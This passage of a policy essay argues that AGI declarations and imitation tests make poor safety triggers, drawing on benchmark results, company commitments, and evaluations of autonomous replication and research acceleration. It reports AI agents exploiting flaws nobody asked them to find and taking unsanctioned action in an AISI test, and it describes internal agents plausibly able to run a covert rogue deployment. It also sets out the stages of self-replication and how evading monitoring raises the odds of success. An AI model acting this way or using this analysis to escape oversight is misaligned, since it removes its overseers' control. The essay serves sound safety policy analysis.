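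According to Johnson, who described the commentary for the university, it starts by removing requirements that people don't meet. No human is always right or can do every cognitive task, so a machine doesn't need to meet either standard. Language models make things up, but people have false memories. A machine also doesn't need a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence, and its internal design can be quite different from a person's. Nor does general intelligence require superintelligence, which the four think people often confuse with it.

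They then look for evidence in the way we do when we judge another person, by accumulating it instead of relying on a single decisive test. The evidence comes in three tiers:

1. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier consists of gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
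3. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would demand more of machines than we demand of nearly all humans.

This is a fairly persuasive argument about intelligence, especially its point that machines shouldn't be held to standards that people fail. But it doesn't support an imitation trigger. Even these defenders of the claim that AGI is here put passing for human in the lowest tier. Their claim also isn't about risk. They treat autonomy as separate from intelligence, while saying that increasing autonomy makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. A regulator could accept everything they say and still not know which model needs stronger safeguards, because their verdict applies to all the leading language models.

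*Turing cycles*, a blog post written in reply, objects more to the question than to the answer. It argues that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term people adopted for something beyond ordinary AI and often use interchangeably with superintelligence. This objection is mostly about connotations, and Chen and colleagues do draw the distinction. The post's other objection, that human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities, matters more for safety rules. It implies that the right answer to the question in the commentary's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. If so, a yes-or-no trigger leaves out which of those abilities the system has, the information a regulator most needs.

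### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Companies have nonetheless made important commitments that depend on the label "AGI". In its Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

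The promise has one real strength as a safety rule. It depends on a forecast, so it can take effect up to two years before a rival reaches AGI. But OpenAI would have to estimate the rival's chance of reaching a goal that nobody has an agreed way to recognize, and also decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help. It would have a strong commercial reason to estimate a low chance and to decide against helping. Read literally, the promise also lapses if OpenAI reaches AGI first, so the company could release itself by declaring that it had done so.

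It is unclear whether the promise still holds. While restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that requires its new for-profit company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles the company will use. This is a weaker duty than keeping the promise. The memorandum also includes a more concrete safety power that doesn't depend on AGI. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

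In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive then published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise to step aside, but the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman also commits to being transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but doesn't mention that the new principles omit the promise.

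### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, under agreements that for several years included a clause limiting its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed. At first OpenAI spoke only of licensing "pre-AGI technologies". In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that under a later agreement AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

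This definition is at least measurable, but it no longer has anything to do with human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone can generate billions in economic value without being generally intelligent.

Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, since a declaration could end or change Microsoft's rights. The companies therefore agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration, as OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's revenue-share arrangement with Microsoft would still last until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032, even for models built after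 AGI, so the companies were already replacing the AGI trigger with dates.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it hadn't changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that AGI no longer served as a contractual trigger.

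These were commercial duties, so their history doesn't directly test AGI as a safety trigger. It still suggests that AGI is hard to define, because two companies with ample legal resources and strong reasons to get the definition right tried a profit figure, then an expert panel, and finally settled on fixed dates. Fixed dates work for payments, which can be made in 2030 whatever the models can do by then, but not for safety rules, because nobody knows when a dangerous capability will appear.

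### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman, who had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

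Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded. Revell's (2026) *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he had made that declaration by September 8. Huang had an obvious interest in the matter, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year.

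The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, test or threshold behind these claims, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. The society therefore compared Astra against the many tests researchers have proposed. For Turing's imitation game, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark measures economically valuable work, which suits the company's own definition of AGI, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials left it out.

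Astra may well be AGI by several reasonable definitions, so Brockman and Huang were not necessarily wrong. But their announcements gave regulators nothing to act on, and no legal checkpoint existed for them to affect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, observed that review before release was voluntary in the United States and that Europe had no such check. Astra did trigger security measures, but through a capability threshold, which the section on company safety policies covers.

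The argument was also about the wrong model, because OpenAI had a more capable one internally. Within days, the company disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It said that an internal system more capable than Astra had generated the proposed proof, and that Astra had then worked on formalizing and verifying it. Independent experts had not yet scrutinized the proof. AGI Society rightly notes that one system's achievements don't count toward whether another is AGI. The safety concern is that a duty triggered by announcing AGI at a product launch would have applied to Astra while the stronger system was already in use inside the company.

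### Is AGI a milestone anyone can act on?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a declaration of this kind should change nobody's plans. When a model crosses a line on a capability scale, nothing happens that is as unmistakable or immediate as a nuclear explosion. The economic effects depend on products, habits and institutions that take years to adapt, so people could recognize a transformative system only in retrospect. Kapoor and Narayanan add that capability isn't the same as power, which also depends on what people allow a system to do, and they doubt there is a critical point after which humans can no longer stay in control.

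The argument works well against AGI as a trigger but less well against triggers in general. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs. It is much less reassuring about misuse, because a terrorist group needs only one copy of a capable model and doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Someone could agree that AGI isn't a milestone and still count a model's ability to coach a novice through making a weapon as a milestone.

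A reasonable argument for keeping a single public marker is that almost anyone can understand the idea of a machine as capable as a person, whereas only specialists follow many of the thresholds in company safety policies. Politicians can campaign on it, and voters can notice when a company breaks a promise that depends on it. Euronews could explain in a few lines what OpenAI had dropped from its principles, which would have been much harder with a threshold for virology tests. Morris and colleagues also expect a shared definition to help people compare models and assess risks, and to give policymakers clear criteria. They note that some people see AGI as the point at which extreme risks begin.

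A public marker only coordinates people if they can all tell when somebody has reached it. The term AGI was already familiar in September 2026, when two of the best-known executives in the industry announced that AGI had arrived, yet observers still had to look for a test. Governments could settle many such arguments by picking one, perhaps the 100% score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which outsiders can assess for themselves. But Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that AI able to cause a pandemic could come before or after AGI. An agreed marker might reasonably oblige a government to hold hearings or review its rules, but it would be reckless to let a developer put off securing a dangerous model until the marker was reached.

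## Uneven capabilities and the timing of danger

How long a developer could hold a dangerous model before it reached such a marker depends on how evenly the model's abilities develop. A *capability profile* lists a system's level of ability in each domain separately. Passing an imitation test and causing harm by a given route require very different profiles, and this difference largely determines whether a model becomes dangerous before or after it passes the test.

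### Every domain or only a few

Judges in a demanding imitation test may ask about anything, so a machine needs roughly human-level ability in every domain they probe to pass. Causing harm requires high ability only in the domains used to cause it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about the spread of capable AI hackers and AI virologists. An AI hacker doesn't need to know virology, an AI virologist doesn't need to be good at writing exploits, and neither needs to remember a personal detail from a conversation three hours earlier.

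The same point can be made with dates. Let t(i) be the date on which a line of systems reaches human level in domain i, and assume that later systems keep the ability. If the judges probe a set of domains J, no system can pass before the last of the dates t(i) in J. If a route to harm requires only human-level ability in a set of domains R, it opens on the last of the dates t(i) in R. When J contains all of R, the route opens no later than the earliest date a system could pass, so the lead time between passing and danger is zero at best and otherwise negative. Other routes to harm can only bring the danger forward, since one open route is enough.

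This result can fail if the route needs more than the human level of ability the test requires, or if it uses a domain the judges never probe. The order then depends on how fast each ability improves. The invented profile below uses the first case, which is more favorable to the imitation test. In it, attacking a computer network takes more skill than the human player has.

| Domain | Human player | Needed for the attack | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
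|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 50 | – | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| Remembering a long conversation | 50 | – | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Sense of how objects behave | 50 | – | 15 | 30 | 52 |
| Planning long tasks | 50 | 60 | 30 | 65 | 80 |
| Computer security | 50 | 80 | 35 | 85 | 95 |

The attack becomes possible in year 3, when planning reaches 65 and security reaches 85. A demanding test that covers all five domains can still tell the machine from the human player that year, because the machine's memory and sense of objects are well below the human's. The machine passes in year 5, so a safety obligation triggered by passing would begin two years after the attack became possible.

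A short test that covers only small talk has the opposite fault of triggering safety obligations too early. The machine passes it in year 1, two years before it can carry out the attack. Defenders could use those two years to prepare, but only by luck, because the test doesn't measure the ability to attack. A companion chatbot with excellent small talk and no knowledge of security would trigger the same obligations for as long as it was on sale, and a hacking program that couldn't chat would never trigger them.

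A safety trigger based on imitation can't be reliably timed to the arrival of dangerous abilities. A short test covers so little that systems without those abilities pass it, while a demanding test covers so much that a system would pass only after acquiring them, if it ever did. A test of middling difficulty might trigger at the right time, but only by chance, because the date of a pass depends on whichever tested ability the system acquires last, and that ability may have nothing to do with the danger. The regulator could improve the timing by telling the judges to probe only planning and security, but that would be a test of dangerous capabilities, and it would no longer matter whether the machine sounded human.

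Allowing a few failures does not help much either. AGI Society describes a proposal by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage that sets ten very different tasks and counts success at eight as strong evidence of generality. In the invented example, the dangerous year 3 system reaches the human player's level in three of the five domains. A harmless system that scored 80, 80, 70, 50 and 20, in the order of the table, would reach that level in four. Any pass mark low enough to include the dangerous system would therefore include the harmless one too.

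How much this matters depends on how closely abilities rise together. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being at human level in any given domain, and that the domains are independent. Its chance of being at human level in all 20 domains that a thorough panel might test is only 12%, while its chance of having both abilities that a two-domain attack needs is 81%. If the abilities always rose together, both chances would be 90%. The argument therefore requires evidence that real systems have uneven abilities.

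### How uneven current models are

The best-known early evidence is a 2023 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it worked faster and better. On a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that looked equally hard to a person fell on different sides of it.

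GPT-4 is long obsolete, but model capabilities are still uneven. The scores below come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, except for the lower ARC-AGI-3 figure, which comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
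| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in many steps | 59.3% |
| ExploitGym | Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 42.4% |
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 41.4% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. A score of 41% on a very hard test of office work might be higher than most office workers would get, but OpenAI's tables give no human scores for comparison. Scores also depend heavily on the test: the two exploit benchmarks measure much the same skill, yet their scores differ by 58 points. The 56-point gap between mathematics and office automation is therefore weak evidence that Astra, compared with people, is worse at office work than at mathematics.

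The security results are easier to interpret because some of them describe what the model did. Experts who tested Astra without its production safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened web browsers. In another evaluation, it discovered and used two such flaws that nobody had asked it to find. OpenAI judged that Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. It was clear that Astra needed stronger safeguards without knowing whether it could automate an office or pass for human.

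ARC-AGI-3 tests players on games whose rules and goals they must work out by trial and error. For a human baseline, ARC Prize, which runs the test, recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and it reports that people can solve every game. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% in a second setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long sessions, and there it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Whether Astra does much worse than ordinary people at these games or better than them therefore depends on how it keeps track of its work.

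OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more lopsided. By July 2026 it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, yet ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on games that ordinary people can solve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the setup, though even a tripled score would have been below 25%. Some of the unevenness therefore comes from the testing and some from the model. An imitation test would pick up both kinds, since a machine that loses track of its reasoning between messages will look odd to a judge whatever the cause.

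Unevenness can also appear within a single test. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge across a broad range of topics. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, had the second-highest accuracy of any model, but that at its highest effort setting it guessed 59% of the time when it didn't have the answer. Such unevenness can make a model less dangerous than its best scores suggest, because a novice following its instructions in a laboratory couldn't easily tell which steps were guesses.

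Comparing people and models on the same scales is the most useful way to judge the timing of danger. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates separate abilities for models and for nine tiers of people, from the average human to committees of experts. By late August 2026, the best models were above every tier on scientific knowledge and reasoning, with probabilities of 85% to 95%. They had probably passed the average person on abstract puzzles but were still below the experts.

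Part of the science scale comes from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Experts scored 43% on its chemistry questions, against 81% for the best model, and 61% on its biology questions, against 88%. The lab warns that such questions reward broad recall more than skill at doing science, and Karnofsky placed this kind of evidence furthest from the real danger. Still, the scores agree with Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who say that AI's biochemical misuse capabilities have passed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks. If nobody took precautions against a weapons-related ability until models had caught up on the puzzles, the precautions would be late.

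### Tasks a computer can check

Reinforcement learning plausibly explains this pattern and suggests which abilities will arrive early. It improves a model by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can check success automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

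*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its authors had frontier agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the results unambiguously. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar divide in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's original plot measured tasks by how long they take a person, and it showed the length of task that frontier models could complete doubling every four months. The update added tasks that call for judgment. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when they designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The update's full title adds that these capabilities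 "are getting harder to measure".

Hacking is easy to check, since an exploit either runs or doesn't, so we should expect the ability to arrive early, as it apparently has. Bengio and colleagues say that new models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A long, probing conversation with an expert judge has no such automatic check, and it requires kinds of judgment in which models still lag. A developer could still train a model to pass for human, perhaps by using judges' verdicts as the reward, but human likeness is less likely to arrive first as a by-product.

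This explanation fits some dangers better than others. Culturing a pathogen gives slow and messy feedback, and some parts of AI research need good judgment about what to try. For harms that depend on those abilities, a demanding imitation test would trigger safety obligations with less delay, but a system would still have to match humans in every other domain to pass.

### Could one general index predict danger?

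A critic can accept these examples but call them exceptions. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so perhaps a single measure of general ability would predict danger well enough. If so, separating domains would be a distraction, and any broad test, perhaps including a demanding imitation test, would serve as a trigger for safety obligations.

The statistical evidence for this objection is strong. Researchers score many models on several benchmarks, then look for the single factor, in effect a weighted sum of the scores, that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used 156 models and 10 benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The figure was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and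 79.4% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Results for older models were less consistent. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests, while *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

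Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has built the most prominent index on this basis. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the underlying data captures about half the variance. A weak second component distinguishes models that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics, and most of these models are versions of Anthropic's Claude.

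The estimates therefore run from about half to about four-fifths. They come from different benchmarks and methods, so the differences between them mean little. The higher ones may also overstate the general factor. *One Capability or Many?* explains that a principal component, which is how it got its own 79.4%, includes noise specific to individual benchmarks as well as the ability they share. But even the lowest estimate is a lot for a single number to explain.

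Much of the agreement between benchmarks, however, comes from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean they rank the models identically) and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will score below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any benchmark, but regulators rarely need help with that comparison. Their hard decisions concern models released within months of each other, which differ much less on any general factor.

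Recent models that score the same on one test can differ greatly on another. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, and differ by only about two points on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 they score 2.55% and 72.44%. The results don't include the setup for each run, so differences in setup may explain some of that gap, though they would have to matter a great deal to explain all of it. A general score can also rise while a particular ability falls. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model than GPT-6.2 Astra, gained two points on its general index but lost three on its index for coding agents, mainly because the model left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

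Epoch AI distinguishes two possible causes of the correlation. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

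For a safety trigger, the worrying possibility is that capabilities rise together only because developers pursue them all at once. The pattern would then last only as long as developers kept doing so. Someone who wanted only a hacking system could pay for only that. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Such systems hardly affect the factor analyses, which draw on models that can attempt a range of language benchmarks. A specialized biology model that can't answer general questions is left off the general scale rather than scored low on it.

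No cutoff on the average score would separate the dangerous systems from the harmless ones. The dangerous year 3 system in the invented profile averages 56, less than the 60 averaged by the harmless companion system described earlier. A dedicated hacking system that scored 0, 10, 10, 60 and 90 could carry out the attack with an average of 34, barely above the harmless year 1 system's 31.

People break the pattern even more clearly than specialized machines do. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* moved from one scale to four because no single scale could produce both orderings, and the four-scale version also predicted left-out scores much better. This is a particular problem for an imitation trigger because an imitation test compares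 a model with a person, and a general factor among models only measures how they rank against each other.

An index also needs a cutoff, and its units give no basis for choosing one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index with IQ because modeling assumptions determine the size of each step in both. Epoch AI partly addresses this by fitting a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. A regulator could use such a curve to find the index value at which models typically do well on a virology test. But somebody has to run the test on enough models to fit the curve, and for some benchmarks the curve won't predict scores well. Correlations between the index and its own benchmarks have a median of 0.90 but go as low as 0.46.

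The objection is partly right. A general index is a reasonable way to decide which general-purpose models need close testing, as training compute is, and ignoring a sudden jump in the index would be foolish. But this doesn't justify using the imitation test, because a regulator who wants a general measure can use the index itself, whose results don't swing widely in response to a persona prompt. Neither measure would show that a model with a middling overall score could write exploits.

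### If the gaps close

Some of the gaps are closing fast. On AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, and ARC Prize's results date the two models less than two months apart. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then gained 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. The gaps between a model's scores have to narrow eventually as its weaker scores rise, because a model that already scores 98% in mathematics has little room to improve there. Its scores will then look more even, even if its real lead in mathematics keeps growing beyond what the test can measure.

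The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extrapolated trends to forecast when models would reach its tiers of human performance. On abstract puzzles, it expected models to match domain experts by spring 2027 and the top performers by mid-2028. On agentic work, long tasks that a model carries out by itself, it expected them to surpass committees of experts by mid-2027. These forecasts rest on thin data, because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Four of its ten runs also placed the human tiers differently, with the best models still below the average person on puzzles. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is widening. Both views can be right if models catch up on each fixed benchmark while researchers keep finding open-ended work that models do badly.

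If the leading models reached at least human level in every domain a judge might probe, a demanding imitation test would stop missing dangerous models at the frontier, provided somebody prompted them to act human. But they would pass only when the last gap closed, too late to recover the time already lost. On the lab's science scale, every model since 2023 has scored above the human baselines, while on puzzles the best models had only probably passed the average person by August 2026. If both findings hold, a trigger that waited for ordinary human performance on puzzles could have come as much as three years after models outdid experts at recalling facts relevant to weapons.

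A demanding test would work better for more distant harms. If a catastrophe requires abilities well beyond any person's, and machines reach human level in every area before they reach that point, a pass would give regulators time to act. But they would have little reason to wait for it, since they could watch the remaining gaps close one by one and act before the last one did. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend tracking several leading indicators in real time, because several imperfect signals together are more useful than any single metric.

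Even then, the gaps would have closed only in the leading general-purpose models. Smaller models could remain as uneven as Inkling 2 Small, and anyone who built a system purely for hacking would have no reason to train it in casual conversation.

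## Autonomous replication and research acceleration

A dedicated hacking system is dangerous mainly because someone may aim it at a target. Two other capabilities matter even if nobody intends any harm. Autonomous replication could keep a system running after its developers decided to shut it down. Research acceleration could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for any of them. Both involve things people do, such as opening accounts, paying bills and running experiments, so an imitation test looks promising for both. Whether human likeness has much to do with either capability depends on the skills it requires.

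### What a system needs to replicate

Autonomous replication is a system's ability to obtain resources and run more copies of itself without human help. A copy of a language model consists of its weights, which take up a great deal of storage in a leading model, and the software that lets the model act. The system must obtain the weights, find money and computing power, start the copy on the new hardware, and *persist*, which means keeping the copy running even though people may be looking for it.

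To replicate autonomously, a system needs all of these abilities, so being good at most of them isn't enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a system succeeds 60% of the time at each of four independent stages. It would complete all four only 13% of the time. Monitoring can matter as much as ability, because the same system would succeed 77% of the time if it could try each stage three times without anyone noticing.

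Copies can also make copies, but as with an infectious disease, their number grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one lasting successor before somebody shuts it down. At a 13% success rate, that takes eight attempts per copy. A modest gain in skill or lapse in monitoring could make the population grow instead of dying out, and testing a single stage would not show which to expect.

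### Testing the stages separately

Nobody can responsibly release a model to see whether it spreads, so evaluators test the stages of replication separately in controlled settings. The best-known set of such tests is RepliBench, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In the original paper, from April 2025, the researchers tested five frontier models on 86 tasks in 20 families. They counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating, but that they could already do many parts of the process and were improving quickly.

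AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get copies running on new hardware and keep access to it. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete the steps in sequence, undetected. It also had no evidence at that point of a model trying to replicate unprompted, which concerns propensity rather than ability.

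These results are now old, and AISI had listed no newer replication scores by late October 2026. It had also found that standard limits on an agent's computing during a test affect its measured ability, so the 2025 scores may have been too low even for 2025 models.

More recent evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies that build them could set up a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents would keep working on their own without anyone at the company knowing or having approved it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the plausible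 robustness to increase substantially within months.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and didn't think central. The assessment is also a judgment about a whole situation, so it can't be compared with the RepliBench figures. Still, it shifts the concern from a model that might one day escape onto the internet to agents that already have computers, credentials and work to do.

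The evidence on propensity has also become less reassuring. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own routine cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Neither this incident nor the break-in at Hugging Face (covered in the section on company safety policies) was replication. But the AISI incident makes the absence of spontaneous replication attempts in 2025 less comforting.

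### A program that spread without a word

A program can replicate without behaving like a human, as computer worms do when they copy themselves from machine to machine. Slammer, a worm that appeared in January 2003, was 376 bytes long, about the length of three or four sentences. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached more than 90% of the computers it could infect. It found computing power and ran further copies of itself without human help, although it couldn't hold even a simple conversation.

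This comparison is arguably too simple. A worm depends on a particular flaw and stops spreading once people repair that flaw. It is also small enough to fit on almost any computer, whereas a leading language model needs a large amount of storage and scarce, expensive chips. Slammer therefore shows that replication as such doesn't require human likeness, but not that a large AI system could replicate without it.

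An AI system would be worse than a worm, though, because it could adapt. When defenders repaired one flaw or closed one account, it could try something else. That takes skill with computer systems and the ability to plan, and a judge learns little about either from small talk. The need for expensive hardware is a better argument for the imitation test, because hardware usually has an owner who wants to be paid and may want to know who is paying, so the system might have to pass as a human customer.

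### Identity checks

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and some sellers of computing power do the same. AISI counts passing these "know-your-customer" checks among the skills that RepliBench covers, and the original RepliBench paper reported that models struggled with them. Here passing for a person is part of the dangerous capability, because a system that can't do it can't open an account, and without an account it may not be able to get money or computing power.

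A regulator who watched for systems that could pass as human would be watching for something relevant to one route to replication, paying for computing power under a false identity. That route is a counterexample to the claim that human likeness is unrelated to danger.

Identity checks provide only limited support for the imitation test. An identity check establishes whether an applicant is a particular, documented person. A human without documents will fail it, whereas the judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests didn't check documents. Doing well at one is therefore poor evidence about the other, and an evaluator worried about identity checks should test them directly. RepliBench already does, but AISI's headline trend may reveal little about them, because AISI describes the 11 evaluations behind that trend as covering weights, computing power, replication and persistence, and doesn't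 mention money.

Also, the check can only stop a system that tries to open a bank account itself. The agents in METR's scenario start on their employer's computers and don't need an account. A person who wanted a system to spread could also open one for it, though the replication would then not be autonomous and the danger would be closer to misuse.

Timing favors the imitation test a little more. GPT-4.5 passed the standard Turing test in a study released in March 2025, when models still couldn't keep copies of themselves running reliably. If persistence is the last skill models acquire, a trigger based on passing for human would have given developers some warning before replication became possible. But they would not have known whether they had a month or ten years, because progress on the remaining stages shows up in scores on those stages, not in a Turing test pass.

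### What it means to double the rate of progress

Research acceleration means that research, especially AI research, goes faster because AI is doing the work. The harm is indirect. Suppose a danger is two years away and the precaution against it takes 18 months to build. If research doubles in speed but the precaution still takes 18 months, the danger arrives in one year and the precaution is six months late, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

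Research requires choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing and running the code, and interpreting the result. AI has taken over some of these tasks more than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression at the company from chatbots that supplied snippets of code, to agents that wrote whole files, to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The remaining step would be for models to build and train their successors.

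The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives the most explicit test of whether acceleration has become dangerous. Anthropic will treat its threshold as met if its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also treat the threshold as met if overall AI capabilities are progressing, or it expects them to progress, at double the earlier rate.

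The doubling has to hold against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

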